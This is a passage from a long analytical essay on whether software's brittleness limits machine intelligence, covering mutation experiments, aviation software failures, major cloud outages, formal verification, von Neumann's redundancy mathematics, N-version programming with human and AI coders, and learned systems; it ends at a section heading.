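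Langdon's more recent work includes a study of memory use in much larger programs. *gem5/Z3/gcc/Clang/Redis glibc Heap Fitness Landscapes* (2025) covers programs of up to 1.3 million lines and finds that their memory use varies much more smoothly with the memory manager's settings than people commonly assume. So some properties of a large digital program do change gradually. But the researchers changed settings, not code, and a program's memory use does not show whether its answers are right.

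If we treat a random edit as a rough substitute for a broken part, we can use the shares from these experiments as $h$ in the formula. The table still assumes that each part works 99.99 percent of the time.

| Share of broken parts that do no harm | Whole works, 10,000 parts | Whole works, 100,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 36.8% (average in Schulte and colleagues) | 53% | 0.18% |
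| 89% (maximum in Langdon and Petke) | 90% | 33% |

With the average share of harmless faults that Schulte and colleagues found, the larger program works 40 times as often as it would if every part were essential, but it still almost never works. Harmless faults alone cannot explain how a program with 100,000 parts runs for weeks, but more reliable parts could. If each part failed only once in ten million times, the program would work 99 percent of the time even if every part were essential.

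Designers can also try to make a program survive the failure of its parts. Parnas had seen this succeed only when engineers could predict likely failures from experience, component failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. Missile defence met none of these conditions, but much other software meets several.

### Is software more fragile than DNA?

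Lanier made a much broader claim in *The Gory Antigora*, a 2006 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He called software the only "informational structure in human experience" that breaks before it bends. He mainly contrasted it with DNA, where he thought a small change usually has little or no effect and only rarely makes an organism unable to live. Evolution can therefore proceed by small steps. Small changes to software, he wrote, too often cause crashes or glitches from which nobody learns anything.

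Software is not the only system in which one small error can cause complete failure. Long before they had software, people misdialed telephone numbers, and one wrong digit did not connect them to someone similar to the person they wanted.

Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, disputed Lanier's biology in *Reply to Lanier*, published in Cato Unbound. He pointed to fruit flies, which can grow legs in place of antennae when a mutation alters one of the homeobox genes that control where body parts grow. He added that DNA and digital media both rely on error-correcting codes, which can fail. People seldom see the worst genetic failures, he said, because most of those affected die in the womb.

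The flies show that a small genetic change can have a large effect, but Lanier said only that disastrous effects were infrequent. A fly with legs on its head is also a strange example of breakage, since the misplaced legs are still recognisably legs. Error correction makes changes rarer, but it does not determine what happens when a change gets through.

Raymond's point about unseen deaths is stronger. Anyone who judges the robustness of DNA by looking at living people leaves out the embryos that did not survive. Impressions of software are biased in the other direction, because users notice crashes but not harmless faults.

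Counts would be better evidence than either man's impressions. Schulte and colleagues cite biological estimates that about 16 percent of mutations in fruit flies and 30 percent in hominids, the family that includes humans, are effectively neutral. These estimates exclude mutations that don't change the gene's product. They also cite a finding that yeast tolerates the loss of almost 40 percent of the genes tested. Their own figure for software, 36.8 percent, does not look unusual beside these. But they warn against drawing conclusions from the comparison, and deleting a whole gene is a different kind of change from moving one line of code.

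These numbers also don't measure part of what Lanier meant by bending. The experiments count a program as harmed if it fails any test and unharmed otherwise, so they cannot show how many changes make a program slightly worse. Organisms may well have far more of these intermediate cases.

The evidence is against Lanier's claim that people can't learn anything from small changes to software. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral variants of each program without using information about the bugs. In 12 of the 55 cases, at least one variant repaired the bug, usually by changing code elsewhere in the program. Random changes can therefore sometimes improve ordinary software, as evolution requires, although repairing a planted bug is a much smaller step than evolving a new ability.

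The comparison with DNA gives little support to the view that machine intelligence is impossible. If Raymond is right that genes are as fragile as programs, fragile instructions have already produced intelligent animals. If Lanier is right that genes tolerate errors much better than programs do, information does not have to be brittle, and engineers may be able to make software more like DNA. In 2006 Lanier still called the core nature of software "the wild card".

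## How reliable has large software proved to be?

Kurzweil answered the argument from crashes by pointing to software that rarely fails. Lanier had called it "essentially impossible" to make computers do complex tasks in a "reliable but modifiable way", without crashes or security breaches. Kurzweil replied that programs already landed a growing share of aircraft and monitored patients in critical care, with very few breakdowns, if any. He knew of no air crash caused by automated landing software, and added that nobody could say the same of people. In 2005 he made the same point to Ray, asking which failure rates Ray found so alarming and saying that human error was more often to blame.

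That was a fair question to put to Kurzweil, but he gave no counts either, and he chose his examples from software that gets unusual care. A landing program does one narrow job, and its makers test it at length before anyone relies on it. Such programs are good evidence that engineers can make complex software reliable, but weaker evidence that they can make it modifiable, which Lanier also asked for.

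Kurzweil also attributed Lanier's gloom to "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for being so immersed in today's difficulties that one misses the long trend. His example was a group of biochemists in 1985 who had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could read all of it in 15 years. If the yearly output doubles, the total after $n$ years is $2^n - 1$ ten-thousandths, which passes the whole genome in the fourteenth year. This projection works only because reading speed is a single quantity that kept growing. Kurzweil had a growth curve for programmers' productivity but none for reliability, and doubling the speed at which code is written does not halve its failures.

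### Two cases from aviation

Kurzweil's argument relied heavily on aircraft, so the later record of flight software is a good test of it. In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had a new feature in the flight control computer called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings. On the first flight, operated by Lion Air, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it.

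The same Lion Air aircraft had the same problem the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely.

MCAS kept running on all of these flights but delivered a wrong command, which is a content failure. The crew that survived did so by disabling MCAS. If the software had stopped running, the aircraft that were lost might have stayed in the air. A count of software crashes alone would include none of these failures.

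*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames a combination of faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. According to KSL's *US House report*, the FAA required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the aircraft could carry passengers again.

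MCAS was not landing software, so it doesn't contradict Kurzweil's narrow statement, but it does weaken his contrast between reliable software and unreliable people. People had designed MCAS to rely on one sensor, and on the flight that landed safely, a person worked out how to overcome the software.

A more recent case is harder to assign to either side. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped by itself. The autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to preliminary findings by US investigators, reported in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

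Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. It warned operators that in the worst case the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down, might move far enough to overstress the airframe. The European regulator ordered airlines to fix each affected aircraft before its next passenger flight. Industry sources in The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) put the number at about 6,000 jets, over half the global fleet.

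The fix was to reinstall the previous version of the software. Software can affect an aircraft's sensitivity to radiation because a single energetic particle can flip a bit in a chip, and designers guard against this partly in software, as Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* Daniels helped write the landing-gear program of the Airbus A380. The program kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its 0s and 1s reversed, so that it could spot a corrupted copy and restore it from another. He suspects that the new A320 version added a function without enough protection of this kind, and that the computer's other channels did not cross-check it, but the investigation was still open in May 2026.

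Because the trouble appeared so soon after the new version came out, Daniels infers that particles flip bits fairly often and that most aircraft systems cope. If he is right, the case supports Kurzweil in this respect. Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320 after plane has sudden* also reports that American Airlines expected the repair to take about two hours on many aircraft. Few mechanical recalls could be completed that quickly.

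It also supports Lanier, because a change to software that already worked introduced the weakness into thousands of aircraft at once. Unlike a worn bolt, which endangers only the aircraft it is in, a software fault is present in every copy of the program.

### Two billion lines

Lanier's ceiling of 10 million lines was wrong when he gave it. Ray's doubt about programs of up to billions of lines took longer to test. Google keeps nearly all its code in one shared repository, which serves tens of thousands of developers, according to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin, 2016). DORA's *Code maintainability* quotes the 2016 figures as about two billion lines in nine million source files, after some 35 million changes over 18 years.

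Those numbers average out to about 220 lines per file and 5,300 changes per day, so people did manage to produce that much software and keep changing it.

However, Google's two billion lines make up many programs rather than one. These programs share some of their parts, but a mistake in one doesn't necessarily stop the others. The Slashdot reader's question of what counts as one program therefore applies here too. The codebase refutes Ray's doubt about how much code people can manage, but it is only weak evidence about how fragile a single program of that size would be.

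Google's code store is better evidence against Lanier's story of the heart and lung programs and the protocol that nobody dared to change. DORA notes that Google's developers can search the entire store and easily change other teams' code. Someone who wants to alter a protocol can therefore find the programs that use it and update them too. This remedy works only within one company, so the heart and lung teams would still be stuck if they worked for different hospitals.

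### Proving that a program is correct

One way to make a large program dependable would be to prove that it has no faults, as Dijkstra hoped after the 1968 conference. The best-known success is seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls memory and divides the processor's time among the other programs.

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a formal verification of the seL4 kernel, meaning a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. They first described in logic what the kernel may do in response to each request, then proved that every step the program can take matches a step the description allows. Such a proof covers all possible inputs, so it avoids Parnas's problem with testing. Subject to the proof's assumptions, it also rules out the simpler causes of crashes, such as dividing by zero or reading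 from a wrong position in memory.

The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing the method, or roughly one person-year for every 435 lines of the kernel. At that rate, verifying the 45 million lines of Windows XP would take more than 100,000 person-years. This estimate is crude, because a second project could reuse the first project's tools, but a larger program also has more connections between its parts to reason about.

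The proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level processor instructions were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The assumption about hardware still fails if a particle flips a bit. Above all, a proof can only show that a program matches its specification. If the specification allows one faulty sensor to push an airliner's nose down, a verified program will allow it too.

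Proving a small kernel correct can make a much larger system safer. The kernel isolates the programs that run on it, so a program that fails cannot overwrite the memory of the others. Engineers can then prove only the kernel, which everything else depends on.

### Keeping faulty software running

Most software has no such proof, so its operators assume it contains faults and try to limit the harm. They measure success by availability, the share of time a service works. A year has about 8,766 hours, so a service with availability $A$ is down for $(1-A) \times 8{,}766$ hours a year.

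| Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3 days 16 hours |
| 99.9% | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5 minutes 16 seconds |

Availability depends on how quickly a service recovers as well as on how often it fails. If a service runs for an average time $U$ between failures and takes an average time $R$ to recover, its availability is $A = U/(U+R)$. A program that crashes every day but restarts in one second is down for about six minutes a year. One that fails once in five years but needs two days of repair is down for an average of almost ten hours a year. Most users would prefer the first program, even though it crashes about 1,800 times as often.

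So a service can be dependable even if its programs are brittle, but operators must first stop a crash from spreading. Operating systems run each program as a separate process with its own memory. If the school's program from the first section used a separate process for every class, the empty class would stop only its own calculation. A supervising program could then restart the stopped process. Restarting also clears bad data that has built up in memory, although it loses any unsaved work.

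Operators take similar care with changes. In a staged release, they give a new version to perhaps one percent of machines and watch for trouble before releasing it more widely. If something goes wrong, they roll back to the previous version, as the airlines did with the A320.

Google's engineers popularised the error budget, a rule for deciding how much change to risk. A team that promises 99.9 percent availability is allowed 8 hours and 46 minutes of downtime a year. The team may keep releasing new features until outages use up that allowance, and then it must stop and work on reliability. Under this rule, Lanier's "reliable but modifiable" is a trade-off, in which a team can have more of one quality by accepting less of the other.

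These methods are evidence against the premise that nobody knows how to offset the fragility of large programs. However, they leave the programs themselves nearly as fragile as before, and they work only where operators can apply them.

### When the protections fail

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update contained data, not new code. It made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, so the program read memory past the end of the list.

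In an ordinary process, that mistake would have stopped one program. CrowdStrike's program ran inside the Windows kernel so that it could watch for intruders, but nothing there isolated the rest of the system from it, so the whole computer stopped. Restarting often did not help, because the program loaded the same file again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing could not reliably download the correction, and staff had to repair many by hand. The company had not released this kind of update in stages. If it had started with one percent of the machines, the update might have crashed only 85,000.

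Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. A database change doubled the size of a file that the company distributes to its machines, and the program that read the file crashed because the file exceeded a fixed size limit. Sites around the world returned errors for about three hours.

The month before, a small fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had caused a widespread outage through a longer chain of failures. The outage lasted more than 15 hours and affected Slack, Snapchat and other services, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to one empty record.

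The record was in DNS, the internet's directory, which turns names into the addresses of machines. It was the record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, in the company's northern Virginia region. AWS adds and removes machines all the time, so it updates the directory automatically. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new list of machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently in separate locations to put the latest list into the directory. AWS used three so that updates would continue if one failed.

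Late on 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but did not check again. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer lists, and a second Enactor installed one of them and began deleting old ones. Just then the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's entry and replaced the new list with its old one. The second Enactor deleted that list as out of date, which left the entry with no addresses and the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

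Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two programs acts first. The fault had caused no trouble until then. Testing each Enactor alone could not have revealed it, and testing them together would have revealed it only with the right delays. It is a good example of the clashes between parts that Lanier describes.

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m. By then the failure had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual computers. EC2's managing program holds a short lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. During the outage, leases ran out across the region. When DynamoDB returned, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out, and it queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the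 incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

EC2 could start new computers again, but their network settings had piled up in another queue, so many started without a working connection. As a result, the program that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, the machines that share out traffic, kept taking healthy machines out of service and returning them after the next successful check. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic switch that removed even more capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle at 9:36 a.m. by disabling the switch. Full recovery took until 2:20 p.m.

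The outage supports Lanier's doubts about error checks. The spare Enactors, the clean-up, the health checks and the automatic switch were all meant to protect the service, but each helped cause or spread the failure. AWS also describes a smaller example in its customer support site, which was built to bypass an account system that failed to respond. During the outage, the account system responded with invalid answers, which is a content failure rather than a crash, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

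Other protections worked. Virtual computers that were already running kept working throughout, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. DynamoDB itself was unavailable for 2 hours and 52 minutes, which is about a third of the downtime allowed in a year at 99.9 percent availability, and more than 30 years' worth at 99.999 percent.

Famous outages do not give a failure rate either, for the same reason that Ray's list of failed probes and satellites did not. AWS promises public summaries only of events with broad and significant effects, so its list leaves out minor failures and the long periods when everything worked.

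### Size or dependence?

The premise that larger programs are more fragile is false if size means lines of code. Google's code repository grew past Ray's limit while its developers changed it thousands of times a day. The faults behind the major outages were tiny, and would have been no larger in a small program. They did so much damage because millions of computers loaded the same file or dozens of services needed the same directory entry.

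A narrower version of the premise still holds. As more programs come to rely on one part, a fault in that part can do more harm, and operators who have made small failures rare may still face an occasional enormous one. Changes add to the risk because a company can send the same mistake to all its customers within minutes. Releasing changes in stages is a simple way to limit the damage, but it would not have caught AWS's race condition, which had been in the system all along.

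This record gives almost no support to the claim that machine intelligence is impossible, and little to the claim that it will come late, since companies kept building larger systems despite the outages. It is relevant to whether an intelligent machine would be reliable, especially if many copies ran the same software or depended on the same few services. It also partly supports Lanier's idea of a planet of helpdesks, because automatic recovery was not enough in the CrowdStrike and AWS failures, and people had to diagnose and repair the faults.

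## Can a reliable machine be built from parts that fail?

Unlike CrowdStrike's and Amazon's computers, living things mostly recover without an engineer. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on some of the first electronic computers, discussed this difference in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. An organism keeps the effect of a malfunction small and repairs the damage at leisure. Engineers designed machines to make errors "as conspicuous, as disastrous, as possible", so that a technician would notice at once and replace the faulty part.

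Von Neumann thought engineers had a reason for stopping a machine at its first error. A machine that had begun to malfunction rarely recovered and usually got worse. Technicians also looked for a fault by finding out which half of the machine contained it, then which half of that half. In a computer with 20,000 vacuum tubes, this method finds a single bad tube in about 15 steps, but it fails if there are several. He called the engineers' attitude "overcaution, generated by ignorance". Stopping at the first error was therefore partly a policy, and engineers could change it once they understood errors better.

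The change would reduce efficiency, though. A nerve signals a higher pressure by firing more often, so losing one pulse hardly matters, but this takes far more pulses than binary notation would. Dijkstra's later proof about heavy bits rests on the same trade-off, and von Neumann stated the general rule that a less efficient notation can be safer from error.

### Taking a vote

Another kind of redundancy is to do the whole calculation several times and take a vote. Von Neumann worked out the limits of this method in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952, published in 1956.

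Suppose three machines answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two machines are wrong, which has probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$. If each machine is wrong 1 percent of the time, the majority is wrong 0.0298 percent of the time, or about once in 3,400 questions. With five machines, at least three must be wrong, and the error rate falls to about 0.001 percent.

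However, something has to count the votes, and that part can fail too. Suppose the voter reverses the result with probability $\varepsilon$. If the inputs are wrong with probability $\eta$, the output is wrong with probability

$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

If the voter is also wrong 1 percent of the time, the final answer is wrong 1.03 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than using one machine without a voter.

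Voting becomes worthwhile in a long calculation, where each step depends on the one before. If a signal passes through 100 components in a row and each reverses it 1 percent of the time, the final signal is wrong 43 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. If every component is instead a voter with three independent inputs, the error rate settles at about 1.03 percent.

This works only if the voters are good enough. To find the limit, write the error rate as $\eta = \tfrac12 - d$, so that $d$ measures how much better than a coin toss the signal is. The formula then becomes

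$$d' = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(\tfrac32 - 2d^2\right)d.$$

Each vote therefore multiplies $d$ by less than $\tfrac32(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is one sixth or more, this factor is at most 1, so every vote weakens the signal until the result is no better than a coin toss. If $\varepsilon$ is below one sixth, votes strengthen a weak signal until it reaches a steady level, and it can last through any number of steps.

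A real computer also has to combine inputs that are supposed to differ, and errors in those inputs add up instead of cancelling. Allowing for this, von Neumann's construction needed components that were wrong less than 0.73 percent of the time. It also needed far too many components, because the three inputs to a vote are independent only if each comes from its own copy of all the earlier steps. Every additional step therefore triples the size of the machine. After 160 steps it would have about $2 \times 10^{76}$ components, more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

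Von Neumann found a method that needs fewer components. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same message. If at least 93 percent of the wires are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7 percent are on, it means no. After each step of the computation, extra components bring nearly unanimous bundles closer to unanimity. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each wrong once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make errors 1,600 times rarer.

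Von Neumann called this impractical with the components of his day, though perhaps not with components as small as neurons. But in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. Gács (1986) noted that reliable computation with unreliable components still needs massive parallelism, and that stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it.

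Still, the proof seriously undermines the claim that large machines must break down because their parts do. A machine can be far more reliable than a long chain of its parts if the parts are good enough and fail independently. Von Neumann admitted that assuming independence was a simplification, and the assumption fits software very poorly.

### When every copy has the same bug

A vote among copies can correct a flipped bit, because a stray particle is unlikely to hit two copies in the same place. Daniels's landing-gear program kept three copies of its critical values for this reason. But a vote among identical programs cannot correct a programmer's mistake. If three computers run the school's program and a secretary sets up an empty class, all three divide by zero.

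The obvious remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Two versions were enough because the aircraft could fly and land safely without the system. A machine that has to keep working needs at least three, so that it can use the majority's output when one version is wrong.

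All this assumes that separate teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases, checking 241 results per case against a thoroughly tested reference program.

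Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that about 127 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. The students also largely agreed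 on which parts of the task were hardest.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Eckhardt and Lee that explains why different programs can often fail on the same inputs. In the model, some inputs are harder than others for every program. Suppose programs fail on 1 percent of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together on 0.01 percent of them. Now suppose one input in 50 is hard, each program has an even chance of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on an easy one. The average is still 1 percent, but two programs now fail together on 0.5 percent of inputs, which is 50 times as often.

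Voting cannot reduce the error rate below the rate of shared failures. The table again uses programs that are each wrong 1 percent of the time. In the last column, one failure in ten occurs in every version at once, and the others are independent.

| Versions | Majority wrong, all failures independent | Majority wrong, one failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0298% | 0.124% |
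| 5 | 0.00099% | 0.1007% |
| 7 | 0.000034% | 0.1000% |

When all failures are independent, every two additional versions make errors about 30 times rarer. When one in ten failures is shared, going from three versions to seven hardly helps, and the system can never be more than ten times as reliable as a single program, however many versions it uses.

The table overstates the harm from faults that only some of the versions share. Knight and Leveson never saw more than eight of their 27 programs fail together, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right in all million cases, though it would have required writing that many programs. They concluded that engineers could not calculate the method's reliability by assuming independence, not that the method was useless.

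Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accuse some critics of making inaccurate statements. In the supporters' favor, Almeida and colleagues cite a later experiment by Cai and colleagues, in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure greatly reduced the number of shared failures.

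Even so, it would be hard to prove that shared failures are rare enough for an airliner. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high. A billion hours of testing, for example, would take one machine about 114,000 years.

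### The experiment with AI programmers

Cost used to be the main practical objection to writing a program many times, and AI has largely removed it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with coding agents, which are AI models that write and test programs over many steps. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests.

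Over half of the 48 programs made no errors in a million cases. But two or more failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem, nor did using different languages. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than needed to contain the points.

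Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Most of this drop came from overruling one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. The worst group failed 419 times, and about 68 percent of groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs.

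In each of the three languages, two or more programs failed together on 419 cases. If two programs in a group of three share a mistake, the group will fail however good the third is. Almeida and colleagues tested programs from 14 language models on three other tasks and also found that combining different programs can improve reliability without removing shared failures.

### Programs that carry on regardless

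Voting leaves each program as brittle as before, but designers can also choose methods in which a single error does less damage. The computer scientist David Ackley blames much of software's fragility on the pursuit of efficiency. In *Beyond Efficiency* (2013), he compared several ways of sorting a list when the computer sometimes gets a comparison wrong. Quicksort left the list in much worse order than bubble sort, which is much slower.

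Sorting a pack of cards shows why. Quicksort picks one card and divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it. If it puts a card on the wrong side, it never compares that card with those on the other side, so the card may end up far from its place. Bubble sort goes through the pack repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping them if necessary. A wrong comparison leaves two neighbouring cards in the wrong order, and a later pass will usually correct it. For 52 cards, bubble sort can need 1,326 comparisons, while quicksort needs about 270 on average, and most of the extra comparisons are wasted when nothing goes wrong.

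Martin Rinard and colleagues at MIT made existing programs more tolerant of errors without changing the programs' methods. In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004), they modified a compiler to add a check to every use of memory. If a program tried to write outside the space that belonged to a piece of data, the check discarded the write. If it tried to read from outside that space, the check supplied a made-up value. In both cases, the program kept running. They tried this on widely used programs, including the Apache web server and several mail programs, which survived inputs that would otherwise have crashed them or let an attacker in.

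CrowdStrike's program crashed millions of computers when it looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. With Rinard's check, the program would have received an invented value and probably kept running. One security rule might have worked badly for a while, but that would have been better than the crashes.

Rinard's approach would be a bad choice for a program that calculates doses of medicine, where a crash is safer than an invented dose. It suits servers because they handle many short and mostly separate requests, so a bad value in one request is unlikely to affect the next. Von Neumann's engineers had good reason to stop at an error in calculations where each step builds on all the earlier ones.

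### Lanier's phenotropic software

Lanier wanted to remove the need for exact agreement between the parts of a program. In his phenotropic design, each part would recognise patterns in the others, as a camera system recognises a face, and would tolerate small errors all the time. Only the connections between parts would work by recognition. The parts themselves would be small enough for programmers to write reliably by ordinary methods.

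In his example of the heart and lung programs, the lung program would work out when the heart beats by measuring pressure, temperature and movement at points on the simulated heart, as if it were a real organ, instead of receiving a message for each beat. If the lung team later wanted to know how pressure rises during a beat, they could measure it without asking every other team to change a protocol.

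Lanier describes an early attempt in *Jaron's World*, his column for Discover magazine. In 1984 he and Andy Hertzfeld, who had written much of the original Macintosh operating system, built a system called Embrace in which one window on the screen could operate another as a person would. A program that needed to add two numbers used the on-screen calculator. Lanier also suggests that web pages might someday use each other in the same way.

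Little came of the idea under its own name. In June 2018, Lewis searched for academic work using the word "phenotropic" and got 104 results, most of them about pharmacology. The most practical project he found was Frénot, Hu, Privat and colleagues' work on networks of household devices. Their energy manager could identify an oven from its pattern of electricity use, so the oven did not have to follow any protocol. Another group designed a programming language in which information spreads between neighbouring pieces of code, but programmers still had to label the information, which Lanier had hoped to avoid. Lewis describes no very large phenotropic program, so Lanier's hope that such programs would be more reliable remained untested.

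Lewis also doubted parts of the design. The lung program needs to know the pressure the heart produces, and Lanier already lets it measure pressure directly, so it is unclear why it should recognise beats as well. Parts that keep adjusting to each other might stop behaving predictably, which would make the whole program harder to understand.

Lewis's best example of the idea is a library catalogue that suggested "lanier jaron" when he typed "lanier jared". The guess was safe because Lewis could check it. When one part of a program misreads another, there may be nobody to check, and the program continues with the wrong information. Phenotropic connections would therefore replace some crashes with content failures, as Rinard's invented values do.

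AI agents now do something close to what Lanier imagined for the web. They read pages designed for people, fill in forms and press buttons. An ordinary program written to press a button at a fixed position fails when a designer moves the button. An agent can usually find it in its new place, though it can also press the wrong one.

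## Do systems that learn escape the brittleness of written programs?

Under Lanier's phenotropic design, people would still write every part of a program by hand. Kurzweil's second reply was that people need not write most of an intelligent machine, because learned systems can grow more complex without becoming brittle. He called the methods for building such systems self-organising, and they included neural networks, Markov models (which learn how likely one event is to follow another) and genetic algorithms (which imitate evolution). He wrote that these methods, when set up well, often behave in subtle ways that their designers could not have predicted, though he did not think they were an easy short cut.

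Kurzweil cited the human genome as evidence that a small program can be enough. The genome is about 800 million bytes long, but he estimated that removing the repetition leaves only 23 million, less than Microsoft Word. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that describing them would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. The genome is therefore too small to list them, so it must specify processes that begin with partly random wiring, which experience then refines.

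In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) raised the estimate to between 30 and 100 million bytes. At 40 characters per line, even 100 million bytes is 2.5 million lines of code, far fewer than the tens of millions that Ray said operating systems already had. The comparison favors Kurzweil, because a genome does nothing outside a living cell, and an engineer imitating the process would also have to supply a substitute for the cell.

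### Learning without copying the brain

Kurzweil proposed working out how each of the brain's several hundred regions processes information and then programming the same methods into a computer, rather than entering human knowledge link by link, as in a huge expert system, or setting up one giant genetic algorithm and waiting for intelligence to evolve. He pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. A speech recognition system that used these models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background sounds. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all the regions within thirty years, by 2031.

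In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked what he took to be Ray Kurzweil's plan to work out the brain's design from the genome. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes Kurzweil's reply that he had proposed no such thing and wanted to use many kinds of research, from studies of single neurons to scans of their connections. His genome argument concerns how much information the brain's design requires, not where engineers should look for it.

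Kurzweil was right that machines would learn, but they did not get there by way of the brain, as he expected. The language models of the 2020s learned from text before scientists had worked out how the brain's regions operate. They are also built differently from the brain, which Kurzweil wrote "is not one big neural net" but hundreds of regions, each organised in its own way. A language model comes close to being one big neural net. Phi, a small Microsoft model, consists mainly of a stack of 32 blocks of the same design (Huang, Di and Li, *Not All Errors Are Equal*, 2026).

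Learning contributed much more than Kurzweil had planned for, but this does not refute him, because he had allowed that copying the brain was not the only route to machine intelligence. Learning also got around Allen and Greaves's objection that somebody would have to understand intelligence in detail before building it.

### What became of digital evolution

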